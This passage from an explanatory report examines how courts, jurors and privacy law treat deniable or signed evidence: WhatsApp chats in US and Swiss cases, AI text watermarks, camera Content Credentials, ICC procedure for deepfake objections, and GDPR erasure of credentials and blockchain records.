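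A provider could add the private mark alongside a strong one, but the strong one would still expose the text. Lawmakers would have to change the duty before a provider could choose privacy for long texts. They might do so if they mainly wanted to monitor how much AI text is in circulation. But the Code is also meant to prevent fraud, impersonation and consumer deception, and a person who has received a suspicious letter needs to know whether AI wrote that letter.

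The Code does not require a watermark in plain text of 200 tokens or fewer, which covers most product reviews and social media posts. A provider could put the private mark there voluntarily, and Han and Hashimoto's tests on 50-token passages suggest that it would work at that length. But people often publish dozens of such posts under one account name, so a platform would have to sample only one or two posts from each account and not keep the colours of the rest.

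## How courts and jurors treat deniable evidence

Regulators can use evidence that provides almost no information about any single text, but a court has to assess a particular message or picture. Courts have handled cryptographically deniable records for years in the form of WhatsApp messages. WhatsApp uses the Signal protocol, which leaves outsiders no cryptographic proof of who wrote a message.

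### What happens when a chat reaches court

Yadav, Gosain and Seamons (2023), in *Cryptographic Deniability*, searched a legal database for US decisions in which WhatsApp chats might have served as evidence, and found 228. In 79 of them the chats were critical to one side's case, and in 76 they supported other evidence. The other 73 mentioned WhatsApp for unrelated reasons. No judge rejected a chat because somebody could have forged it, and no party made an argument based on the cryptography.

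Some defendants called the messages unreliable. In *United States v. Ojimba*, the defendant argued that WhatsApp was vulnerable to hacking, but the court wanted persuasive evidence and left the question of reliability to the jury. In *United States v. Ozbirn*, a forensic analyst recovered messages from the defendant's own phone that were nearly identical to the recipients' screenshots.

*Real-World Deniability in Messaging* (Collins, Colombo and Huguenin-Dumittan, 2025) examines 341 Swiss criminal decisions that mention WhatsApp, 140 of which used chats as evidence. Only two people denied writing the messages, and both failed. One suggested that somebody had altered the documents. The judges found this unconvincing, refused to have the phones analysed, and added that the result would have been the same without the messages. The other blamed an impostor with a new phone number, but the judges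 thought the content pointed to the man himself and found the supposed plot too Machiavellian to believe.

These figures show that parties rarely raise forgery, but not how a judge would treat a well-supported claim of it, because nobody in either collection made one. Written decisions also leave out cases that prosecutors dropped or parties settled, where a denial may have worked. A defendant whose own phone contains the messages gains little from explaining that the recipient could have invented them.

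### What made mock jurors believe a denial

In *Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?*, Reitinger, Malkin and colleagues tested denials in two online surveys, in December 2021 and February 2022. They asked 1,200 Americans to imagine serving on a jury. The prosecution accused a state governor of signing a bill in exchange for money, and its only evidence was a screenshot of a text message. Each participant then saw one defence.

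The first survey tested six defences, each on 100 people. The table compares the odds that a participant would answer more favourably to the governor.

| What the defence presented | Odds compared with a bare denial |
|---|---|
| A statement that the screenshot was fake | 1 |
| Cryptographers explaining, in technical terms, that no proof of authorship existed | 5.6 |
| Cryptographers explaining this in plain language | 6.3 |
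| A description of the governor's messaging app, which let users edit any chat, with a sample fake | 8.5 |
| The same app for participants to try | 10.7 |
| Evidence that the governor's side had mixed fake messages with real ones in advance | 7.0 |

Two-thirds of the people who read the bare denial thought the governor had definitely or probably taken the bribe, and only 5 per cent thought the governor probably had not. A tenth said the denial made them more inclined to believe the accusation. Most readers believed the accusation even though about 70 per cent of all participants had faked a screenshot or thought they could.

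Any evidence supporting the defence made people much less likely to believe the accusation. At most 29 per cent of those who saw such evidence still believed the accusation, and the figure was 13 per cent among those who tried the app. Nearly everyone who thought guilt and innocence equally likely voted to acquit, so the defence did not have to prove forgery.

The differences between the five supported defences were small enough to be due to chance, so the second survey tested three of them on 200 people each. Participants who tried the forging app believed the denial significantly more than those who read the plain-language expert. Trying the app was not significantly more convincing than reading about it, and Reitinger and colleagues report no test showing that reading about it was more convincing than the expert. Verdicts did not differ significantly between defences.

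Simpler language did not make the experts more persuasive. People disagreed about the fake messages sent in advance, partly because the sample message was silly and partly because some couldn't imagine the governor's staff writing an incriminating message as a test.

These jurors saw only a screenshot and a rebuttal. Asked what else might change their minds, many wanted money trails, sworn witnesses or phone calls, which a real prosecutor would try to supply. The sample was also younger and more liberal than the US population, and the study predates today's image generators.

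Jurors found forgery most believable when they could do it themselves, which is a problem for the man the police officer struck. The officer's lawyer might hand jurors a tablet and let them generate a picture of the same street. A valid signature from a genuine camera would counter that demonstration, but if the phone's signing key had become public after 30 days, the lawyer could sign the fake in front of them.

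For *Deniable Encrypted Messaging*, Rajendran, Yadav and colleagues (2024) changed the Signal app so that users could rewrite any message stored on their own phone, including its sender and time. Thirty-five US students used it in a made-up quarrel between roommates about rent. They found it easy to use and understood what it made possible, but disagreed about when people should have it, and most said it would not make them switch apps. The study was small and did not test whether a roommate's denial would convince anyone with a stake in whether it was true.

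### Why courts accept evidence that anyone could forge

Leiken and Park (2026), in *On the Credibility of Deniable Communication in Court*, argue that even a judge who fully understands the cryptography should admit deniable messages. A court that excluded everything that could be faked would have almost nothing left to consider, since witnesses can lie, people can copy handwriting, and a thief with a stolen key can sign a document.

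Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. To authenticate an unsigned copy of the protest picture, the journalist could testify that the photographer sent it that evening. The other side could ask what the journalist stood to gain, or compare the file with the copy on the photographer's phone. A journalist who lied would risk prosecution for perjury. Under Rule 902, an expert can instead certify a copy taken directly from a device, and the other side gets notice and a chance to object.

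Evidence must also be relevant, meaning that it makes some fact that matters more or less probable. A deniable transcript fails this test in a cryptographic model, because a forger could have produced any other transcript just as easily. In practice, though, forging takes effort and a motive, so a transcript can reasonably change a juror's mind.

Leiken and Park cite the case of Alger Hiss, a former US official who claimed in the 1940s that typewritten documents used against him were forgeries. The courts let jurors see the documents and hear the experts disagree. The first jury could not agree on a verdict, and the second convicted him. Leiken and Park mistakenly say that both juries reached the same verdict, and they take this as a sign that the system works. The case supports their claim that courts have long lived with uncertainty about whether evidence is genuine, but it is poor evidence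 that juries resolve that uncertainty reliably. Leiken and Park also note that juries sometimes side with the expert whose science is worse.

Others see the same record as a failure. In *Value of deniability*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Gutmann (2014) called technical deniability a "geek fantasy" that would mostly annoy the judge. Yadav and colleagues call deniability ineffective. Collins and colleagues want messaging services either to make it work in practice or to stop claiming it, and they propose that Signal let all users edit their stored messages, partly because only wealthy defendants can currently hire an expert to explain how a forgery might have happened.

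The two camps agree about what judges do but disagree about the purpose of deniability. People who expect a court to throw out their messages are mistaken, but the mistake is easy to make. Yadav and colleagues surveyed 664 Americans, and only 0.6 per cent correctly interpreted the definition of deniability on OTR's website. Leiken and Park see a more modest purpose for deniability, which is to make the parties rely on witnesses and circumstances because no signature can settle the matter.

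That is a real benefit, but nobody has measured it, and none of these studies showed jurors a signed message. In the bribery experiment, the unsigned screenshot convinced two-thirds of the people who heard only a denial, so a signature could have won over at most the remaining third. A signature would have mattered more against the stronger defences, which left no more than 29 per cent convinced.

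### What makes a denial credible

Leiken and Park propose the term credibility for what cryptographic definitions leave out. It has three elements:

- **The threshold of believability** is how good a forgery must be to convince a particular audience. A crudely edited photograph may fool friends on Instagram, but not the forensic examiner in a criminal case.
- **Ease of forgery** is how much skill, money and effort a forgery of that quality takes. An efficient algorithm counts for little if nobody has built a usable tool.
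- **Default retention** is how long the record survives if nobody does anything special to keep or delete it.

A conversation on a walk in the woods leaves no record and is easy to misreport. An email with a provider's signature is hard to forge and may last for decades. An unsigned letter is easy to forge, but people give it more weight than a retelling because it lasts. By the same reasoning, a chat on a phone is convincing because its owner only had to leave it there if it's real, while faking it would have taken some work.

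A time-stamped Content Credential is similar to the signed email. Making its signature expire would only make forgery easier, and perhaps not by much in practice, because no popular app would let people sign pictures with somebody else's expired key. A phone maker could add a button for that, like the editing feature proposed for Signal. This would make both denials and backdated fake pictures more believable.

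Changing how long files are kept can be more effective, but the timing matters. A US court punished the South Korean company Kolon for deleting files after the chemical company DuPont had sued it. Nobody could recover the files, but traces showed they had been deleted. In one of the Swiss cases, the judges counted the fact that WhatsApp messages had disappeared from a defendant's phone as a further sign of guilt. A newsroom that routinely deletes its sources' original files after a month is therefore in a better position than one that starts deleting when the police call. Even routine deletion must stop once the newsroom expects a lawsuit in which the files might matter.

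### Blackmailers, employers and police

Most denials are made to people other than judges. A blackmailer may only need to convince a victim's husband. Yadav and colleagues asked 12 people how they would react if a friend showed them an insulting chat from another friend. Nine said they would fully trust the chat on the phone, even if the friend showing it had a history of lying. In the larger survey, a chat added most to people's trust when they distrusted the person showing it.

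A forged chat can therefore serve a blackmailer almost as well as a real one, and removing signatures from real material protects victims less than one would expect from the cryptography alone. Removing them helps more when the blackmailer is a stranger whose word people have no reason to trust. A person threatened with the release of an intimate photograph can now plausibly say that AI made it, but not if it has a valid camera signature. Few people want strangers to be able to authenticate such a picture, so a phone that signs everything by default creates a risk for little benefit.

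An employer can act on suspicion alone. The chemical plant's managers could move the employee to worse shifts because a detector found a watermark, or because the statement came from software that only one office uses. Whistleblower laws may forbid this, but the employee would first have to show why it happened. Cryptographic deniability would help if the case reached a tribunal. Before then, the employee needs the managers to have no reason to suspect them.

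The photographer has the same problem with the police. Once they get a name from the wedding picture, they can check phone records and seek a warrant to search the phone, even if the signature would not convince a jury. Unlike deniable signatures, unlinkable certificates protect the photographer at this earlier stage.

Using a protective tool can draw attention. In *United States v. Ciuca*, an agent seeking a search warrant wrote that criminals often use WhatsApp because of its strong encryption. A camera setting called "deniable mode" would draw similar suspicion if only a few people used it. Reitinger and colleagues anticipated this problem and told the jurors in their study that the governor was required to use the editable messaging app.

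Deniability can still help when a questioner has little time. Collins and colleagues cite interviews with activists in the Sudanese revolution, some of whom put decoy messages on their phones in case of arrest. A decoy might satisfy a soldier who scrolls through a phone for two minutes, but not a laboratory that keeps it for a month.

### Victims who need the proof to last

People who receive threats usually want proof of who sent them. Collins and colleagues accept that if anyone could easily edit a chat, recipients of abusive messages might no longer be able to prove who wrote them. Of the people Yadav and colleagues surveyed, 98 per cent could describe an occasion when they had needed proof of what somebody had sent, and 82 per cent called such proof very important. For deniability, 61 per cent could describe an occasion when they had needed it, and 23 per cent called it very important.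 Earlier questions about verifying senders may have pushed people towards proof, and the survey did not focus on whistleblowers or dissidents, who need deniability most. But abuse victims are vulnerable too, and a design that protects people who leak information also protects people who send threats.

War crimes trials often begin years after the alleged crimes, long after a 30-day signature would have stopped being proof. Videos may be the best evidence left by then, because witnesses may have died or fled. In 2017 the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, that relied on social media videos of alleged executions.

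The liar's dividend is a particular danger here, because a defendant can dismiss a genuine video as AI-generated in one sentence, while refuting the claim may take months and expensive experts. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof before the International Criminal Court*, calls such objections synthetic doubt and proposes a procedure for them:

1. The party offering the video explains where it came from, who collected it and how they preserved it. They also disclose any credential, watermark or AI label they know of.
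2. A party who wants a closer examination gives a concrete reason to doubt this particular video, such as a missing original, conflicting versions, or a detector alert about one segment. Saying that videos can be faked is not enough.
3. The judges choose a proportionate response. They may order disclosure, hear an expert, look for supporting evidence, give the video less weight or, exceptionally, exclude it.

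Dashti argues that the accused can be required to point to a problem with a video, without proving it, despite the ICC statute's ban on placing any burden of rebuttal on the accused. If the judges refuse a closer examination, the accused can still dispute how much weight the video deserves. ICC defendants must already give notice of an alibi, and this does not make them prove their innocence. The argument holds only if the defence can examine the file, so Dashti wants judges to consider ordering disclosure before they reject an objection as too vague. No ICC chamber has yet ruled on a fully developed objection of this kind.

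Investigators can supply part of the lasting proof themselves by hashing a video on the day they collect it, which lets them show later that nobody has changed it since. The hash cannot show that the video was genuine when uploaded, so they still have to compare it with satellite images, weather records and witnesses' accounts. Their notes may also name the person who filmed it. Dashti recommends documenting the collection in a form that investigators can disclose or summarise without endangering the source.

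### Why a missing credential should ordinarily be neutral

Most people who film atrocities use ordinary phones that don't digitally sign their recordings, and their videos often reach investigators through messaging apps and social media. Dashti concludes that a missing credential should ordinarily count neither for nor against a file.

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, generated 12,000 images, videos and sound recordings with AI and tested whether their C2PA credentials survived processing. A C2PA check recognised 99.8 per cent of the untouched files, but none after compression and cropping or after processing that imitated a social media upload. The study did not test camera photographs, but the same processing would break their credentials too, because it changes the bytes that the hash covers.

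How much a missing credential should lower a judge's confidence in a file depends on how often genuine files arrive without one. Suppose a judge is 90 per cent sure that a video is genuine, and that fakes never carry a valid camera credential. If 98 per cent of genuine videos from that conflict also arrive without one, the judge should still be about 90 per cent sure. But if a news agency says the file came straight from a staff camera that signs everything, so that only 2 per cent of its genuine files lack a credential, the judge's confidence should fall to about 15 per cent unless the agency can explain why the credential is missing. Dashti makes the same exception where a credential should reasonably have existed and there is evidence that somebody removed or contradicted it.

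Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, by contrast, argue that courts should demand more corroboration as fakes become cheaper to make, and that a verifiable chain of provenance is the most efficient way to provide it. They propose that domestic courts combine the results of a credential check, a watermark check and a zero-knowledge proof about the model that made the file into one score, and require a score of at least 10.

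Their formula would reject every ordinary photograph, because a file with none of the three marks scores zero. It also has a more basic fault. With the weights they publish for domestic courts, a file that passes all three checks perfectly gets

(1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 3,

so nothing could ever reach 10. Their measurements of how marks disappear are useful, but courts should not adopt the score.

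Once most phones sign pictures and platforms keep the credentials, a judge may reasonably ask why a new picture has none. The judge's conclusion should still depend on which phone took the picture, how the file was shared and how much danger the photographer faced, since a frightened witness has a good reason to remove a credential.

### Proposed US rules for AI evidence

US federal courts do not yet have a special rule for evidence that AI may have fabricated, but the judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted one. Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who claims that AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a stricter test than the current one. In 2025 the committee decided to hold the draft in reserve because few deepfakes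 had reached the courts.

Courts can catch some deepfakes under existing rules. In September 2025, a California judge threw out *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* after the plaintiffs offered deepfake videos of real people as genuine recordings.

Under the draft, an objector must show more than under Dashti's procedure, which requires a concrete reason but not evidence of fabrication. This stricter requirement would stop the officer's lawyer from disputing the protest picture with a general remark about AI. It would also make it harder for a poor defendant to challenge the prosecution's video when the only clue is that it has no original. The draft does not mention credentials, but a missing credential alone could hardly support a finding of fabrication while so many genuine files lack them.

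A second proposal, Rule 707, would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standards that apply to expert testimony. The judiciary published it in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The Supreme Court must approve a new rule and Congress then has time to block it, so Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2027 on the normal timetable.

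If the plant employee's managers offered a watermark detector's result in court without an expert, the rule would probably require them to show that the method was reliable and suited to a text of that length. If the detector were closed, they would need the AI company's help to show this.

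## How erasure law applies to signed and watermarked files

Judges rarely reject a record because somebody could have forged it, so the photographer and the plant employee may want the record deleted. In Europe they can request this under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A request can succeed only if the credential, watermark or log entry is personal data and the GDPR applies to whoever holds it.

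### When a credential is personal data

Under Article 4(1), personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. People are identifiable if somebody could single them out directly or indirectly, for example through a name, an identification number or location data. The test covers every means of identification that somebody is reasonably likely to use.

In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held, in a case against the truck maker Scania, that a vehicle identification number is personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to a person. The serial number of a camera's certificate is similar. Most strangers can learn little from it, but the police can match it with the one in the wedding picture. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, takes a similar view of hardware identifiers in its draft *Guidelines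 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026).

The same information can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. In *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice summarises in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board (SRB) had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that coded data is not personal for everyone in every case, which Chiara (2025) calls a relative approach in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*. But whether the SRB had to tell people about Deloitte depended on its own ability to identify them, not Deloitte's.

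A one-use certificate from an issuer that keeps no names might therefore be anonymous for an ordinary reader. But under the EDPB draft, data is personal for both holder and recipient if the holder is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who may be able to identify the person. The draft counts the police among those whose ability to do so may matter. A newspaper that publishes the protest picture with a reused certificate should therefore treat that certificate as personal data, although no court or regulator appears to have ruled on a Content Credential.

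Anthropic says Claude's watermark contains nothing about the user, and such a watermark identifies nobody by itself. A mark made with one customer's key is personal data for the provider, which can look up the account. A detector's result can become personal data when somebody attaches it to a name. If the plant's managers write in an employee's file that the employee used AI to invent a complaint, the note is personal data about the employee whether or not it is true, and the employee can ask them to correct or erase it.

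The GDPR's existing definition of personal data still applies, but it may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that data should not become personal for a holder merely because a later recipient could identify somebody. Under that proposal, the GDPR would not cover a manifest repository that couldn't identify the photographer, and the photographer would have no right to make it delete anything, even if the police could trace the certificate. National governments rejected the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October, which keeps the existing definition and adds standards for coded data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy rules,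 which the campaign group noyb analysed for its *Ranking* (2026) of the members.

### What Article 17 lets people demand

A request for erasure goes to the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Under Article 17, someone can request erasure of their data if the controller no longer needs it or has used it unlawfully. They can also do so if they have withdrawn consent and the controller has no other legal basis, or if they have objected to a use that the controller cannot justify with a stronger reason.

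The exceptions to the right to erasure matter more for news pictures. A controller may keep data it needs for freedom of expression and information, to meet a duty under EU or national law, or for legal claims. It may also keep data for archiving in the public interest or for research, if erasure would seriously impair that work.

The officer and the man on the ground also have these rights, because the protest picture shows them and so is their personal data too. The officer can ask the newspaper to delete it. In *Buivids* (2019), the Court of Justice held that data protection law applied to a Latvian man who had filmed police officers in a police station and put the video on YouTube, but that he could rely on the exemption for journalism if his only purpose was to inform the public. A newspaper reporting violence by an officer on duty has a strong case for the same exemption.

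That protection can weaken with time, at least for private people. In *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted an order requiring a newspaper to remove a driver's name from the online version of a 1994 article about a fatal crash. The driver had served his sentence long before. An officer could cite the case in 2046, but an officer's record helps people judge the police, so the public has more reason to want it than a private motorist's.

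The injured man may want his data kept rather than erased. Under Article 18, a person who needs data for a legal claim can ask a controller to keep it after the controller no longer needs it. He could ask a repository to preserve the picture of him, while the photographer asks it to delete the manifest. The repository could satisfy both by keeping the picture without the certificate, but the picture would then be weaker evidence. If he needs the certificate to prove his claim, the repository has to weigh his interest against the photographer's safety.

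### Who holds what

The table shows how these rules apply to six records. Five relate to the protest picture, and the sixth is the AI provider's log, which holds the employee's draft.

| Record | Controller | Main ground for erasure | Likely exception | Can the holder delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy on a friend's phone | None, while the friend's use is purely private | None under the GDPR | Private use is outside the law | Yes, if the friend agrees |
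| Manifest repository | The operator, perhaps jointly with the publisher | Withdrawn consent or an objection | News, public archives, legal claims | Yes, though backups may take longer |
| Issuer's customer records | The issuer, often the phone's maker | The issuer no longer needs them | A legal duty to keep them, legal claims | Yes |
| Time-stamping authority's log | The authority | The authority no longer needs it | A legal duty to keep evidence, legal claims | Yes, but the stamp stays in the file |
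| AI provider's log | The provider, or an employer that supplies the account | No further need, withdrawn consent or an objection | Legal claims, a legal duty | Yes |
| Public ledger entry | Whoever wrote it, and sometimes the operators of the ledger's computers | Unlawful use or an objection | News or archiving, if permanence is justified | Usually not |

The friend's copy is outside the GDPR because the law exempts purely personal or household activity. The exemption ends if the friend posts the picture on an open website. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice refused the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who wrote about her colleagues on a public web page. The photographer also becomes a controller by publishing the picture. Controllers normally have to identify themselves, which would defeat the photographer's purpose, so the photographer depends on national exemptions for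 journalism.

If the repository and the newspaper jointly decide how to use the manifest, the photographer can send the erasure request to either. The repository must delete the fingerprint as well as the manifest, or a search could still find an entry for the picture. The invisible watermark would remain in every copy, but its identifier would no longer lead to a manifest.

An issuer needs a certificate's serial number for as long as it may have to revoke the certificate, but that doesn't justify keeping the customer's name with it. A time-stamping authority may have less choice, because EU law requires authorities with the official status of qualified trust service provider to keep relevant records as evidence for court cases. An authority can be on C2PA's trust list without that status, but it then needs another justification for keeping the records.

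The employee should check who supplied the AI account. If it came with the plant's subscription, the plant normally controls the log and the AI company only stores it on the plant's behalf, so an erasure request would go to the managers the employee is hiding from.

The exception for legal duties covers only the law of the EU or its member states, so an American order to preserve chats, like the one OpenAI received, doesn't qualify by itself. A provider could still argue that it needs the chats for legal claims. It is unsettled how much it may keep on that ground, and about how many unrelated users.

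Timing also favours investigators. A controller must answer an erasure request within a month and can extend that by two months for complicated cases, while a European production order normally gives a service ten days. A prosecutor can order a covered service to preserve data for 60 days while preparing a request for it. Once the police have a copy, the GDPR no longer governs that copy. A separate directive gives people a right to erasure against the police, but officers can keep data they need as evidence.

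### Copies and search results

Article 17(2) requires a controller that must erase data it has made public to take reasonable steps, taking account of cost and available technology, to tell other controllers about the request. In *Proximus* (2022), the Court of Justice applied similar duties to a Belgian telephone directory. After a subscriber withdrew consent, the company had to inform the operator that had supplied the data, the other directories that had received it, and search engines.

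These steps consist of passing on a message, and each recipient then decides whether an exception lets it keep its copy. If the newspaper removed the protest picture, it could write to the news sites that had republished it, but not to thousands of strangers who had saved it.

The best-known erasure right, the removal of search results, is even less useful to the photographer. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a search engine may have to remove results from a search for a person's name, even if the web page itself stays online lawfully. This helps someone whose name leads employers to an old story. But an investigator with the protest picture already has the certificate and is looking for the name, so removing results from searches for the photographer's name would not stop a search for the certificate's serial number.

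Because the wedding picture is on their own website, the photographer can replace it with an unsigned copy and ask an internet archive to delete its copies. This would prevent anyone who starts looking afterwards from making the match, but the police may already have collected the old version.

### Asking without confessing

Some custodians don't know whose data they hold. Under Article 11, a controller that doesn't need to identify people doesn't have to collect extra information just to answer their requests. If it can show that it can't identify the person asking, the right to erasure doesn't apply unless that person provides information that makes identification possible.

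To have a manifest deleted, the photographer would need to show that it concerns them, which could amount to a confession. After deleting the manifest, the repository would probably keep the correspondence, because it has to be able to prove that it handled requests properly. That correspondence would include the photographer's name and a description of the picture.

A repository could avoid this by giving each uploader a secret deletion code that works without a name. It could also send the photographer a random number to sign with the phone's key, but this works only if the phone still has the key and its software allows such signatures. Neither method helps if somebody else uploaded the manifest and the phone no longer has the key. No regulator appears to have decided whether a repository must accept such proof instead of an identity document.

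Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, controllers must delete or anonymise personal data when they no longer need it, even if nobody asks. A repository that removed certificates from its copies after a fixed period would protect photographers who are too frightened to request erasure. But it might also destroy evidence the injured man needs in court, so the period should reflect how long trials take as well as how long the police may be looking for the photographer.

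### Records that nobody can delete

Suppose the newspaper writes the protest picture's hash to a public blockchain to prove that the picture existed on 15 May. It can't delete the entry afterwards, because thousands of computers keep copies.

On 7 July 2026 the EDPB finalised its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*. It warns that technical impossibility is no excuse for breaking the GDPR, so controllers must plan for erasure before they write anything to a blockchain. If they can't delete an entry, they must be able to anonymise it on request by deleting the off-chain data that links it to a person.

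A plain hash of a published photograph fails this test. Anyone with the picture can compute the same hash and find the entry, and the newspaper can't delete everybody's copies. The EDPB generally considers plain hashes insufficient for personal data on a public blockchain. It suggests mixing a long random value, called a salt, into the hash, or using a cryptographic commitment. A common commitment is

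C = m·G + r·Q,

where m is the picture's hash, r is a secret random number, and G and Q are fixed public points on an elliptic curve. The newspaper publishes C and keeps r. If the date comes into dispute, it reveals r and anybody can check the equation. Nobody can feasibly find a second r that makes C fit a different picture, so the newspaper can't switch pictures later.

However, such a second r exists for every possible picture. Once the newspaper deletes r, the entry fits all pictures equally well, and even unlimited computing power couldn't show which one it recorded. The photographer gets effective erasure, but the newspaper also loses its proof of the date. If the police copied r beforehand, deleting it doesn't protect the photographer from them.

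The blockchain also shows which account wrote the entry. The newspaper's account doesn't necessarily identify the photographer, but an account the photographer uses for other purposes could. The EDPB treats public keys as personal data when they can identify people, and applies limits on storage to the keys and to the transactions signed with them.

It isn't always clear who must answer an erasure request. The operators of a blockchain's computers may be controllers if they decisively influence how the chain uses data, and the EDPB encourages them to form a legal body that can take responsibility. The EDPB also prefers blockchains on which a known authority decides who may take part. The photographer's consent to permanent storage does not solve the problem either. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) reports a recommendation against relying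 on consent for transactions with individuals if the blockchain gives no way to delete their data.

During the consultation, Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani objected that compliance might mean deleting an entire blockchain, which they saw as out of touch with how the technology works. The final guidelines still mention that possibility for designers who failed to plan for deletion. The objection is strong in the case of somebody trying to clean up an old public chain, but much weaker for a newspaper choosing where to put a new record, because an ordinary time-stamp would prove the same date without a permanent public entry.

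### Whether breaking a link is enough

A controller can sometimes satisfy an erasure request without destroying all the data. In 2018 the Austrian data protection authority accepted that a company had complied by removing the connection between its records and the person. The EDPB's blockchain guidelines also accept effective anonymisation where deletion is impracticable. But the EDPB's draft on anonymisation expressly does not address laws that require erasure of the original data, so it remains unsettled whether anonymisation generally satisfies an erasure request.

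Suppose the phone's maker deletes the table that links certificates to customers. Whether that makes the certificate in the protest picture anonymous depends on what information other people have. If the phone used one certificate for everything, the wedding picture still reveals the photographer's name. If every picture had its own certificate and the maker kept no other trace, the certificate would probably be anonymous, but the picture's location, time or sensor noise could still identify the photographer.

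Athenas Zephyr Consulting asked the EDPB whether a hash becomes anonymous once nobody has the salt. In its final guidelines, the EDPB accepts that nobody should then be able to link the hash to the original data, provided that the salt never leaked and the algorithm stays secure. In its report on the consultation, however, the EDPB (2026) declined to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. A company that destroys its salts therefore has a good argument that its hashes are anonymous, but it cannot be sure that regulators will agree.

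The argument is much weaker for publishing an expired signing key. This would make the signature on the protest picture easier to deny, but the signature would still match the public key in the wedding picture. European regulators advised in 2007 that information can be personal data even if it is untrue or unproven, and an accusation is still about the photographer when it becomes easier to deny.

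Publishing the key might still help a company comply with Article 25, which requires controllers to build data protection into their systems. The company could argue that expiring signatures reduce the harm from leaks. Anonymisation would also require that nobody could reasonably connect the signature to the photographer. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on whether publishing a key helps satisfy Article 25 or counts as anonymisation.

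### Narrower rights in the United States

In the United States, deletion rights come mainly from state law. California lets people ask a business to delete personal information it collected from them. The photographer could use this right against their phone's maker, but not against a repository that received the manifest from a newspaper. The law mainly covers commercial businesses above a certain size, so a non-profit news archive would normally be exempt. It also has exceptions for free speech and legal duties.

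California's definition of personal information excludes much lawfully public information, including what people have made public themselves, so a company that copied the signed wedding picture from the photographer's website would probably not have to delete it. The GDPR has no such general exclusion, so the photographer could at least make a European company justify keeping the picture.

Virginia's right to deletion also covers data that a company obtained from others, but the company can keep that data if it stops using it for most purposes. This prevents unwanted advertising, but the police can still demand the record.

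California residents can also use a single state website to ask all registered data brokers, companies that sell information about people they don't deal with directly, to delete their data. Brokers have had to act on these requests since August 2026. A broker selling a searchable collection of camera certificates could object that it gathered them all from public pictures.

### Why a signature survives erasure

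A verifier needs only three things to check the mathematics of a signature:

Verify(public key, claim, signature) = valid or invalid.

All three are in the file, so the verifier doesn't need anything from the phone's maker, the repository or the newspaper. A copy saved on 15 May will still pass this test after all of them have deleted their records. The time-stamp is also in the file and remains convincing after the authority deletes its log. An AI watermark stays detectable after the provider deletes its record of the conversation.

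The photographer could ask the issuer to revoke the certificate, though the right to erasure doesn't clearly include this. Revocation would also be a poor remedy, because it would give the officer a reason to call the picture unreliable, and the serial number that leads to the wedding picture would stay in the file.

If every custodian instead agrees to delete what it holds, the police still have the signed file and perhaps a copy of the wedding picture. The public has mostly screenshots and stripped copies, and without the repository's manifest, nobody can recover the evidence that these came from a genuine camera. The injured man would have to ask the police for the best remaining proof that one of their officers hit him.
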